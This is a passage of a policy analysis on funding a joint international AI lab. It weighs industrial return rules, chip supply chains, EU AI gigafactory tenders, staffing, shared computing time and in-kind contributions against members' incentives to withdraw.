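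Most of these figures follow from simple assumptions. At €65,000 each, 200,000 superchips cost €13 billion, and 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year cost €4.5 billion over three years. The €1.5 billion energy figure is harder to reproduce. The report assumes 470 megawatts of computing equipment running at 80 percent of capacity, plus a quarter more electricity for cooling and other overheads. At its price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of electricity would cost about €0.9 billion.

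That error would hardly change the total. A bigger problem is that these are 2024 prices for a chip that was then new, and a lab that started in 2027 would buy a different one. The proportions are probably still a fair guide, because chips cost more than anything else in any large AI data centre.

### What twenty members would get back

Suppose 20 countries, not including the United States, split the €31.5 billion equally, paying €1.575 billion each. (Real members would probably pay according to the size of their economies.) Suppose also that the lab wants to award as much work as it can by nationality, as ESA does.

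The chips and most of the networking would come from outside the membership. Suppose that firms in member countries could supply a fifth of the networking, or €1 billion worth of items such as cables and optical parts. Suppose also that half of the €6.5 billion for physical infrastructure buys equipment that many countries can make, such as transformers and chillers, and the other half pays for construction on site. The lab could then award contracts worth €4.25 billion, or 13 percent of its budget, by nationality. An equal split would give each member's firms about €213 million over three years.

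Construction, energy and other operations come to €5.75 billion, and this money goes wherever the data centres are. The €4.5 billion for staff goes to the research hub. The table is for a lab with five data centre sites and a research hub, each in a different country. The last column uses ESA's return coefficient.

| | Members | Each receives | Back per euro paid | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
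| Host of the research hub | 1 | €4.71 billion | €2.99 | 6.5 |
| Host of a data centre | 5 | €1.36 billion | €0.87 | 1.9 |
| Everyone else | 14 | €0.21 billion | €0.13 | 0.3 |

The hosts' coefficients look generous because ESA's method only compares members with each other, so it ignores the €17 billion that leaves the membership. Even so, 14 of the 20 members would have coefficients of 0.3, far below the 0.8 minimum in ESA's convention.

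For a country of 10 million people, €213 million over three years is about €7 per head each year, much more than the 16 cents per head that American industry has received from ITER. But the country's finance ministry would also see that it was paying about €52 per head each year.

The lab could try to compensate the 14 by giving them all the equipment orders, which would raise their return to 19 cents per euro. The result doesn't depend much on the guesses about what members can make. Even if the lab could place its entire networking and infrastructure budget by nationality, with an equal share for each member, the 14 would get back only 37 cents per euro.

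Building a data centre in every member country would share the money more evenly, but it would damage the lab's work because chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly at high speed, and long distances between them slow down the whole run. ITER's members, by contrast, could make the same magnet cable in several countries because the pieces only had to fit together at the end. Juijn and colleagues expected governments to ask for a site each, and argued that agreeing would be an unacceptably inefficient use of public money. They would accept at most five campuses, with 40,000 superchips each.

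### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, mostly in Taiwan. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which contain mirrors made by Zeiss in Germany. Japanese firms supply many of the silicon wafers and chemicals. The fast memory next to each processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging.

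An order from the lab would therefore involve companies in about six countries, of which only the Netherlands and Germany are in the EU. Even the companies in those two countries would be only loosely connected to the order. ASML sells machines to TSMC, which uses them for years to make chips for many customers, so ASML's sales aren't tied to a particular Nvidia chip. If the Netherlands left the lab, TSMC would need as many of ASML's machines as before, and ASML would have no reason to object.

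Nvidia would have little more reason to defend the lab. The lab would spend €13 billion on Nvidia's superchips over three years, or roughly $5 billion a year. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in a single quarter, so the lab's yearly spending would equal about five days of revenue. Google alone had ordered 400,000 GB200 superchips by the time of the 2024 report, twice as many as the lab would buy.

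Nvidia can also sell a cancelled order to another customer as long as private buyers are competing for its chips. Large American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres this year, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*. In the support model, such a sale has the same effect as replacement spending, except that no government has to pay for it.

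This would change if AI investment slumped and private companies cut their orders. A public lab with a fixed budget would then become a valuable customer, and its suppliers might work hard to keep it. But finance ministries would also be most likely to question their spending on an AI lab during a slump.

Nvidia may want good relations with governments for other reasons, such as export rules and competition cases. So far, though, governments seem more worried about getting chips than Nvidia is about losing their orders. After a trade deal with the United States, the European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to make sure European projects could get hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

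Nvidia is also based in California and has few employees who could press a Portuguese or Polish minister to stay in the lab. If the United States were a member, up to 54 percent of the budget in the example could count as its industrial return. The American government might then have a strong reason to stay, but 19 other countries would be paying for that return.

### Work that more members could do

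Many countries can supply the less prominent parts of a data centre. Infineon in Germany and STMicroelectronics, which has factories in France and Italy, make power chips, an older and simpler type that controls the flow of electricity to the processors. Firms package and test ordinary chips in Malaysia, Vietnam and Portugal. Schneider Electric in France and Siemens in Germany make power equipment, and Danfoss in Denmark makes parts for cooling systems.

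These orders would suit a return rule because the lab could move them between countries without much loss of quality. But the suppliers would have little reason to defend the lab, because they also sell to the private data centres that Nvidia supplies. A transformer factory with a long waiting list would lose little if one customer dropped out.

Only ITER could use the central solenoid that General Atomics was making, so a cancelled order would have left its factory idle. By contrast, almost everything a joint AI lab needs is useful to any other large data centre. This saves the lab money, since it can buy from companies that already know how to make the parts, but it also means that few of those companies would depend on the lab.

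The lab could deliberately create dependent suppliers by ordering hardware that nobody else buys yet, such as AI chips designed in Europe. The EU has moved cautiously in this direction with its plan for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that private companies will run with public support. In its *Tender Specifications* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, expects bidders to have European software working within four years of opening. But it only encourages them to consider European chips for the second phase, if the chips are good enough. Bidders may also set aside part of their hardware orders for European start-ups, according to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

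If a joint lab spent a tenth of its chip budget, or €1.3 billion, on European chips that did half as much computing per euro as Nvidia's, it would lose 5 percent of its computing power. In return, one or two young companies would get most of their revenue from the lab and have good reason to lobby for it. That loss looks small next to the cost of ITER's duplicate factories. But TSMC would probably still make the chips in Taiwan, so the European jobs would mostly be for designers in one or two cities. If the lab bought from start-ups in all 20 countries, it would lose much more computing power, and each company would get about €65 million over three years, which is too little to develop an advanced AI chip.

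### Jobs and taxes at a data centre

Data centres employ many people during construction and few afterwards. JLARC, the research body of Virginia's legislature, studied the state's very large data centre industry in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). At a typical 250,000-square-foot building, about 1,500 people were on site at the peak of construction, which took 12 to 18 months. Once open, the building employed about 50 people full time, around half of them contractors.

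If each of the lab's five campuses had two buildings of this size (a guess), the buildings would provide about 500 permanent jobs, or 100 per campus. A town of a few thousand people would notice 100 new jobs, but a national legislator from another district probably wouldn't. Construction would employ far more people, but they would have moved on to other sites before most members had to decide whether to renew their funding.

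Local taxes can be a better reason to want a data centre. JLARC found that data centres provided between less than 1 percent and 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities where the industry is well established. At the upper end, a county would have to cut services or raise other taxes if its data centres closed.

A joint lab might not pay these taxes, though. Host countries usually exempt international organisations such as CERN from direct taxation, and a lab founded by treaty would probably ask for the same. The host town would then have the building, the traffic and the power lines without the revenue that makes data centres attractive in Virginia. The members could agree to pay the town a yearly sum instead, which would be a cheap way to win local support.

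A data centre's use of power and water also creates opponents. Residents may fear higher electricity bills or shortages, whether or not the data centre would cause them, and this can give a local politician a reason to campaign against the project that built it. A factory that makes magnets for a distant reactor rarely provokes such opposition. Even a government that welcomes data centres can run out of capacity for them. KUT News reported in August 2026 on a pause in grid approvals in Texas.

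### The competition to host gigafactories

Regions still compete to host data centres, as the EU's AI gigafactories show. On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven of them, four medium-sized and three large. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. An earlier, informal call had drawn 77 proposals for sites in ten countries, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

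EuroHPC JU has not chosen any sites yet. Bids were originally due on 12 November. EuroHPC JU has since extended the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budget procedures and commit their money (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The deadline for large sites moved first to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission expects to announce the winners early in 2027.

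Much of the public money is also uncertain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reported that only about €1 billion was committed. This matches the EU's share of the first phase, which is €100 million for each medium-sized site and €200 million for each large one. The other €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

Eighteen countries have signed the agreement to buy computing time from the gigafactories together. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten of them as "participating" and eight as "contributing". The ten participating countries are the same ten that had possible sites. France offered to order €100 million of computing capacity as soon as the call opened, but only from a site in France.

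As in the European Launcher Challenge, governments are mainly paying for projects at home, and the rules encourage this. According to answers that EuroHPC JU published before the call, a government commits money for a site on its own territory and owes nothing if no site there wins. It may still buy computing time from a gigafactory abroad.

Industrial return may not be their only reason. The call strongly emphasises keeping data and AI systems under European law, and France said it would use its capacity for public services, research and hospitals. A government may want a data centre at home to avoid depending on a foreign one, even if the site creates hardly any jobs. That motive could help a joint lab, because hosts would value their sites more, but it could also harm the lab, because other members would be less willing to pay for computers in another country.

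A joint lab couldn't use the same rule. In the 20-member example, the 14 countries that host neither a site nor the research hub provide €22 billion of the €31.5 billion. If they owed nothing after losing the competition, the lab would lose 70 percent of its budget. If they had to pay anyway, they might turn against the lab, as some representatives turned against the Super Collider after Texas won it.

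Telia, a Swedish telecoms company, and its partners have tried to avoid choosing a single host country by bidding to build one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The tender allows this if at least one site eventually has computing power equal to 75,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips; the other sites can be smaller. A joint lab could likewise add small data centres in more countries, because running a finished model for users is much easier to divide between sites than training one. However, each small site would have even fewer permanent jobs than the main ones.

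### A town in Catalonia

The main site in Spain's bid is at Móra la Nova, a town of about 3,300 people in southern Catalonia. *Mora la Nova i el tren de la IA* (Tena, July 2026) reports that the nearby nuclear plant at Ascó is due to start closing in about four years, and that local officials hope the gigafactory will replace it as the area's main industry. The Catalan government expects more than €3 billion in investment. One of its ministers defended the choice of site by saying that not everything should have to go through Barcelona (Segre, *Aprobada la venta del suelo para la gigafactoría de IA*).

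On 17 November the government ordered the sale of 132,000 square metres of public land to the company behind the bid. Two days earlier, more than 1,000 people had marched between Móra la Nova and the town across the river. About 250 organisations supported the march, which called for a moratorium on several large energy and industrial projects in the countryside, according to RTVE's *El Govern mou fitxa per impulsar la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026). A separate campaign opposes the gigafactory over its use of water and electricity. Alexandre (2026), in *La gigafactoria d’IA de Móra la Nova consumirà l’electricitat de 180.000 llars*, says it will use as much electricity as 180,000 homes. The government replies that the site will use renewable energy and recycle water.

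The gigafactory had organised opponents before anyone knew whether it would be built, though the march doesn't show that most residents are against it. So many organisations backed the march that people probably came from a wide area, and they were also protesting against wind farms and other developments. The gigafactory's supporters in the town have only the hope of jobs, and may lose interest if there are few.

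The most powerful supporters aren't local in any case. Spain's national and regional governments are bidding together with the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the software firm Multiverse Computing. The bid also includes a second site in the Madrid region, according to Europa Press' *El Incasòl venderá los terrenos para la gigafactoría de IA*. In Italy, cities from Genoa to Milan have come up as possible sites, but Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* describes a bid led by large companies with state shareholders, such as TIM and Poste Italiane. The article raises the question of whether the host areas will play any real part in the development or only provide space for the buildings.

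National companies could be better allies against withdrawal than a small town. They already deal with ministers, who usually decide whether to leave an international project. But these companies have many other businesses to protect. TelecomTV reports that Deutsche Telekom, which is considering a joint bid in Germany, is still wary of the economics. A company that hesitates to join when public money is on offer probably won't fight very hard for the project after the money has been paid.

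### What a region keeps if its country leaves

A data centre would still be useful if its country left the joint lab. The host could sell the site to a private operator or rent it out, and the local jobs would continue. Juijn and colleagues present this as an advantage, arguing that if the lab's research failed, it could recover most of its investment in infrastructure by renting the chips to companies and academics. The same option would limit the losses of a government that wanted to leave.

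In the 20-member example, each data centre country receives €1.36 billion over the first three years, but most of this pays for construction and equipment. Once the site is running, spending on energy and other operations brings in about €170 million a year. If the site were sold, a private owner would need about as much electricity and as many technicians, so the region would lose little. It might even gain, because a private company would pay local taxes.

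Gigafactories will be largely private from the beginning. Each will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and the companies that build it will also own and operate it. The EU will buy computing time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, spreading its payments over a period such as five years, and national governments will contribute at least as much again. After that, the companies can keep the site open for commercial customers even if the governments stop buying time.

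The tender does require a public body to approve any substantial change in a gigafactory's ownership, finances or strategic purpose. This could stop a sale to an unsuitable company, but it wouldn't make the region care whether its country stayed in a joint project. In Móra la Nova, the planning rules also leave room for other users. They allow AI, supercomputing, intensive data processing or equivalent activities on the site, according to Europa Press' *Catalunya aprueba el planeamiento urbanístico de la gigafactoría de IA*.

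A joint lab could make a sale harder by owning the buildings and leasing the land for decades. If a host country left, the lab would keep its data centre there. But the host would still control the roads, electricity supply and police, so the other members would depend on its goodwill. They could also keep enough spare capacity elsewhere to manage without any one site, which would reduce the damage from an exit but wouldn't give the host a reason to stay.

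Some features would be hard to sell. A lab that worked on dangerous AI systems might need expensive security that ordinary customers wouldn't pay for. But the most valuable parts of a used data centre are probably its building and its connection to the grid, and both would suit a private buyer. Where new connections are hard to get, the site could be worth more than it cost.

### Chips change faster than suppliers can learn

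General Atomics and its subcontractors had sixteen years to learn how to build ITER's solenoid, and the design stayed much the same throughout.

Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every year or two. The EU first announced its gigafactories in February 2025. If it signs contracts in 2027 and the sites open within the required 18 months, the first will probably start work in 2028 or early 2029, several chip generations after the announcement. The tender requires bidders to install the latest chips available and uses the H100 only as a unit of measurement. If a joint lab reserved an order for a country whose firms needed ten years to learn the work, the computer would be out of production before those firms could supply the part.

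Cooling and power equipment changes more slowly, but new chips can make it obsolete too. Each generation of chips tends to use more electricity and give off more heat in the same space, so a firm that has set up production for one generation may have to redesign its product for the next. Companies with many customers can spread the cost, but this would be much harder for a small supplier that a return rule had brought into the business and that sold only to the lab.

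Having to replace equipment often might help the lab keep its suppliers' support. Support from ITER's suppliers falls as they finish their deliveries, whereas an AI lab would keep buying. EuroHPC JU treats computing equipment as lasting about five years. If the lab replaced its chips and networking that often, at the prices in the 2024 report, it would spend another €18 billion each time.

Very little of that money would go to members' own firms. On the earlier assumptions, each of the 20 countries would pay €900 million for every new set of equipment, and its firms would receive about €50 million. The recurring orders are the ones that members are least able to fill. Every five years, a government with doubts about the lab would also have a convenient time to leave, when the old chips were nearly worthless and it had not yet paid for the new ones.

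## Staff, computing time and in-kind shares in a joint AI lab

The suppliers of a joint AI lab would have plenty of other customers, so they would have little reason to fight a member's withdrawal. The people who worked at the lab or used its computers might care more. In Austria, physicists with no supply contracts campaigned harder to stay in CERN than any company did. A lab could offer jobs, training and computing time to every member, though it couldn't give them all chip contracts.

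### Jobs at the lab

CERN has more than 2,500 staff, and the ITER Organization has around 1,000. An AI lab with the 3,000 staff that Juijn and colleagues proposed would employ more people than either, but in fewer places. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped to design and build CERN's largest accelerator, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Most of them worked for institutions in their home countries, so physicists across the member states had careers that depended on the machine. ITER's members likewise have engineers at home, in their Domestic Agencies and factories.

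The AI lab's staff would mostly be researchers, software engineers and security specialists living near one research hub. If the 20 members split the jobs equally, each country would get 150. Those 150 people would spend their salaries in the host country, and few politicians at home would hear from them.

The lab could create jobs in other countries by paying for research there. In *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes combining in-house teams with programmes that fund universities and companies. If the lab spent a tenth of its €4.5 billion staff budget this way and divided it equally, each of 20 members would get €7.5 million a year, enough for 75 researchers at €100,000 each. That is half as many people as in the equal split of lab jobs, for a tenth of the money, and they would all work in their own countries. But the programme directors are supposed to fund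 the most promising ideas, and dividing the money equally would prevent that.

### Secondment and national quotas

Under secondment, a university, company or government body lends an employee to the lab for a fixed period. The employer usually keeps paying the salary and gets the person back with new skills. EuroHPC can already use seconded national experts.

If 1,000 of the lab's staff were on two-year secondments, each of 20 members would have 50 people there and would replace 25 of them every year, so about 250 people from each country would work at the lab over ten years. Their employers would have a reason to oppose withdrawal, because it would end the training, but they would keep what their staff had already learned. Secondment therefore discourages withdrawal only while the lab has something new to teach. For example, Austria's plan to leave CERN threatened Lower Austria's cancer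 centre because the centre's engineers still needed the training. The province would have had less to lose a few years later.

A secondment scheme would also be awkward to run. The lab would have to vet and train 500 newcomers a year, and it would lose them about when they became most useful. A university researcher paid €80,000 (an invented figure) might work beside a colleague who costs the lab €500,000, the average in the 2024 proposal. If the lab made up the difference, some secondees wouldn't want to go home.

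A quota reserving posts for each member's nationals would be easy to explain to a parliament, but skilled people aren't evenly spread across countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* cites a study that places 55 percent of top AI talent in the United States and Britain. If every country had 150 posts, the lab would have to turn away strong candidates from some members and hire weaker ones from others.

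EuroHPC restricted hiring by nationality, and the Centre for Future Generations argues that an AI lab should not do the same. EuroHPC recruited only 21 people in 2023, which brought its staff to 36. It blamed the slow hiring on a small administrative team and a shortage of specialists, so the nationality rule may have had little effect on recruitment.

### Whether researchers would defend the lab

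An average of €500,000 per person is generous for a public body, but private companies can pay the best-known researchers far more. In June 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One such bonus would pay for about 170 of the lab's staff for a year. Few researchers get such offers, but those who do are the ones whose resignation or protest a minister would notice.

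Pay is not the only thing that attracts researchers. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics have moved to private companies largely because they wanted to test ideas on bigger computers, which a joint lab could also offer. Britain's AI Safety Institute hired well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Irving on a government budget, but the EU's AI Office struggled to find a lead scientific adviser. Chatham House reports the hope that a public lab would attract people who care more about the public benefit than about profit, but warns that they may lose interest if the most capable models are all elsewhere.

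A joint AI lab might not be able to count on its researchers to defend it, even if it can hire good ones. Particle physicists fought for CERN because no other laboratory had its accelerator. An AI researcher whose country was leaving the lab could take a private job, probably for more money, and might find that easier than organising a petition. The most committed defenders would probably be the few researchers whose work no company would fund, such as those doing some kinds of safety research.

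### How EuroHPC divides computing time

A much larger group could benefit from the lab's computers without working there. EuroHPC already gives governments computing time in return for money. Under a 2021 EU regulation, the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running a top-class supercomputer, and the host country, or a group of countries called a hosting consortium, pays the rest. The EU gets computing time in proportion to its share of the cost, up to 50 percent for top-class machines and 35 percent for mid-range ones. The host country or consortium gets the remaining time, and consortium members agree among themselves how to divide it.

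The LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, belongs to a consortium. The EU paid about half of the machine's cost and gets half of its computing time. Finland paid about a quarter, and other countries, including Belgium, Norway and Poland, paid the rest in return for computing time of their own.

Researchers from any EU country, and from countries associated with the relevant EU programmes, can compete for the EU's share of computing time. It is free for public-sector users and for some business research. Companies using it for commercial work pay market prices, and together they can get at most 20 percent of the EU's share.

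These rules help researchers but do little to keep countries in a consortium. If Poland gave up its share of LUMI, Polish universities could still apply for the EU's half. To discourage withdrawal, a joint AI lab would have to give access only to users in paying countries.

With that limit, computing time would have an advantage over contracts, because the lab could cut off a country's users soon after the country missed a payment and give the time to others. ITER has no such power, because a member that withholds its cash can keep paying its own factories. The universities and companies that lost access would also know which government to blame. The threat of losing computing time could therefore discourage missed payments as well as formal exit, which few other benefits could do.

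### What a share of the computers would be worth

If the 20-member lab kept 70 percent of its computing power for its own research and divided the other 30 percent equally among its members, each country could use 3,000 superchips. The EU limits its computing investment in a single "AI factory", a public supercomputer with support for AI companies, to €400 million. The Centre for Future Generations estimated in 2025 that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 superchips.

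Excluding staff, the lab's budget is €27 billion over three years. Providing each country's 1.5 percent of the computing power would therefore cost about €405 million, or 26 cents for every euro the country paid. The 14 countries with neither a data centre nor the research hub would get back twice as much in computing time as in contracts, which would be worth 13 cents per euro.

The lab would have to give up almost a third of its computing power for this, but it would lose less if members' researchers used that power on problems the lab wanted to solve.

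Computing time still couldn't justify membership by itself. Each country would pay €525 million a year and receive computing time that cost €135 million to provide. If commercial providers charged 50 percent more than the lab's cost, a government could leave, rent the same capacity for about €200 million and save more than €320 million. It would stay only if it valued what the lab did with the other 70 percent of the computing time.

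Commercial prices matter less to researchers who use the lab's computers for free, but those researchers may still find a grant to rent a new computer more useful than free time on one with old chips and a long queue. A government that wanted to leave could offer such grants to the same universities. This replacement spending would be unusually convenient because a research group can move to a commercial service in weeks, while a magnet factory may need years to find other work.

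In a chip shortage, members might find no computing time to rent elsewhere, so they would guard their access to the lab closely. Users would defend the lab most in a shortage and least in a glut. Suppliers would defend it most in a glut, because they would need its orders only when other customers had stopped buying. A lab backed by both groups would have some support in either market, though perhaps not much when supply and demand were closer to balance.

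### Who would speak up for access

The lab's users would be more widely spread among its members than its suppliers would. Every member has universities, which will still be there after the current contracts end. Universities would also continue to have a stake in the lab, because a research group that has finished one experiment usually wants to run another.

Evidence from EuroHPC suggests that demand for computing time can start small. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) reports that EuroHPC received 120 applications related to AI between 2021 and September 2023. Of these, 30 were for its larger allocations, and eight of those projects were running. The other 90 were for small amounts of time to test or develop software. EuroHPC has since created a separate route for AI projects, so the numbers are probably much higher now.

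Bas and Acelas doubted that Europe's leading AI companies would want public computing time. France's Mistral was using Microsoft's computers, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had built a data centre with private partners. The new AI route also offered at most 20 percent of the time on suitable machines. The examples are from 2024, but the reasoning still seems right. A company big enough to influence a minister can probably buy its own computing time, and the companies that most need free computing time are small.

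The EU's planned gigafactories will have similar users. A 2026 change to the rules lets the EU own a share of their computing time and pass it on to start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026). The European Commission also promises access for researchers, established industry and public authorities in *EuroHPC Regulation amended strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities*. Public authorities may be the most useful allies. A hospital system that relied on the lab's computers every day would find it harder to switch to other computers than a research group would, and it already has a minister's attention.

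Other scientists might want their country to withdraw. If the €525 million came from its research budget, biologists and climate scientists could reasonably ask for the money back. Austria's physicists faced some resentment of this kind over spending of €16 million a year.

### Paying in chips, electricity and sites

Members could also contribute in kind and receive a fixed credit, as at ITER. EuroHPC instead credits contributors for their actual costs, which an outside auditor certifies. A fixed credit gives members a reason to keep costs down, whereas under EuroHPC's method a member that spends more gets more credit.

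A fixed credit would work badly for chips. Suppose a member promises 10,000 superchips at the 2024 price of €65,000 each, for a credit of €650 million, and the price of the same amount of computing falls by 40 percent a year (an invented rate).

| Delivery | Credit | Cost to the member |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | €650m | €650m |
| After one year | €650m | €390m |
| After two years | €650m | €234m |
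| After three years | €650m | €140m |

At ITER, a late component usually costs the member more. Here, the member would save €510 million by waiting three years, and the lab would receive obsolete equipment. (In a shortage prices could rise instead, and then the member would lose by waiting.)

The lab could credit members for the computing power they supply instead of for each chip, but members would then have to agree on how to measure it. Bas and Acelas note that Nvidia claimed its GB200 system was up to 4 times as fast as the previous generation at training large models and up to 30 times as fast at running them. A member supplying the new chips would want the lab to use the figure of 30.

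The fairest way to value contributed chips would probably be to credit each hour of computing when the lab used it, at that year's market price. Chips delivered early would earn more credit because they would do more work. But the lab would in effect be renting the chips, and their owner could take them back at any time, which would make it easier to leave.

If the lab owned the chips, it would have to decide what a departing member could recover. The Centre for Future Generations puts the average life of AI chips at four years. Writing off the €650 million evenly over that time would leave the chips with a book value of €325 million after two years. At the invented rate, the lab could then replace them for €234 million. A refund at book value would therefore reward the member for leaving by paying it €91 million more than the chips were worth.

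EuroHPC's rules avoid this problem for its biggest machines. A host can't take over a machine until at least five years after the machine passes its acceptance test, and the host must then pay EuroHPC whatever the machine is still worth. A joint lab could likewise keep all chips until they were out of date and refund nothing. Members would be giving up less than it seems, since the chips would soon lose most of their value.

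Electricity is easier to value, because a megawatt-hour is as useful in the fifth year as in the first. On the 2024 assumptions, one of five equal data centres would use about €58 million of electricity a year. If the market price doubled, a host country with a fixed credit would be supplying €115 million of power for €58 million of credit, and it might prefer to sell the power. A host that left could also turn the electricity off, so the lab would need a contract with the power company that didn't depend on the country's membership.

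The Centre for Future Generations suggests that host countries could finance their own infrastructure. This is a sensible way to charge them for the jobs and construction they gain, but a host that left the project would keep the building, and sites last much longer than chips.

Valuing seconded staff at cost would penalise countries with low salaries for sending equally good people. Fifty people on €80,000 a year would earn their country €4 million of credit at cost, but €25 million at the lab's average of €500,000. Even €25 million is less than 5 percent of a member's annual payment, so few members could pay much of their share by seconding staff.

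### More members and more people to vet

Nearly every way of giving members a bigger stake would also give more people access to the lab. Juijn and colleagues propose dividing the lab's work into two tiers, with security levels taken from a scale by RAND, an American research institute. Open research would have security at levels 1 and 2, which should stop amateurs and most opportunistic professionals. Sensitive work would have security at levels 3 and 4. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Staff doing sensitive work would also face occasional integrity tests.

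Suppose each person with access to the most sensitive models has a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaking them in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent a year with 500 such people and about 45 percent with 3,000. These numbers are invented, and good vetting would lower the risk, but the risk grows quickly with the number of people.

Vetting is harder when staff come from many countries. If they came from 20, the lab would need 20 governments to share background checks and trust each other's work. Secondment is a bigger problem, because its purpose is to send people home with what they have learned. The lab could keep secondees out of the upper tier, but their employers would then gain mostly knowledge that the lab intended to publish anyway.

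The Centre for Future Generations' *RAISE the bar submission* argues for concentrating computers and in-house teams so that the lab can control access strictly as its research becomes more dangerous. It also proposes connecting this hub to a network of researchers across Europe. Concentration also makes it easier for researchers to exchange ideas and for chips to exchange data. Each new site would need its own guards, network protection and inspections, and a thief would need to find only one weak site.

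The case for wider participation is partly about money and partly about trust. Max Reddel of the same think tank said "the bigger the group, the more successful it will be" in Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Switzerland has strong AI researchers and one of the world's fastest supercomputers, but the EU already excludes non-members from some projects in areas such as cyber security. Chatham House says that CERN's many members help protect it from capture by special interests. One member, or a large technology company, could more easily dominate a lab run by two or three governments.

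Reddel's think tank can argue for both because a country can belong to a lab without hosting any of it. Under the think tank's 2025 plan, full members would have votes and access to the most secure models, while partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work. This seems a workable compromise, but the two groups would have very different reasons to stay. A full member that left would lose access to models it couldn't buy elsewhere, while a partial member could read much of the published research without paying.

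Private companies may be another obstacle to broad access. Chatham House notes that a lab studying the safety of the most advanced models would need access to them, which could put their owners' secrets at risk. A company would probably be more willing to share a model with a small team in one secure building than with researchers answering to 20 governments.

### Three return rules compared

The lab could guarantee each member a proportional share of the work, adjust payments after awarding it, or offer computing time instead.

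In the 20-member example, €14.5 billion of the €31.5 billion would stay within the membership. To give every country a return coefficient of at least 0.8, the lab would have to move more than €5 billion of construction, operations and research jobs out of the host countries, which in practice would require many more sites.

The second rule is ESA's proposed fair contribution, under which each country pays in proportion to the work it wins. The lab could then choose the best sites and suppliers. But the country with the research hub would pay €10.2 billion instead of €1.6 billion, and would get only €4.7 billion back in work. Each data centre host would pay about €3 billion, and the other countries about €0.5 billion each. Every member would have a coefficient of 1, but no finance minister would want their country to host the hub or a data centre. The rule suits ESA better because ESA buys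 most of what it needs from its own members.

With computing time, payments could stay equal and the lab could still buy from anyone.

| | Strict proportion | Adjustment after the award | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, because of extra sites and suppliers | Low for the lab, very high for hosts | 30 percent of computing power in the example |
| Speed | Slow | Quick purchases, slow arguments over bills | Quick |
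| Security | Poor, with many sites to protect | Good, with few sites | Good if outside users have separate machines |
| Resistance to exit | Some, but the sites and suppliers have other customers | Weak, since most members have little work and hosts pay heavily | Fair in a shortage, weak when capacity is cheap |

Computing time looks like the best of the three for an AI lab, mainly because it does the least harm to the lab's work. But it would give members less reason to stay than the table suggests if they let the computers grow old. To avoid this, the lab could replace a quarter of its chips each year instead of all of them every four years. At 2024 prices, chips and networking would then cost €4.5 billion a year, or €225 million for each of 20 members. Engineers would have to run large jobs on a mixture of old and new equipment, which is less efficient, but a departing country would always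 be giving up some nearly new machines.
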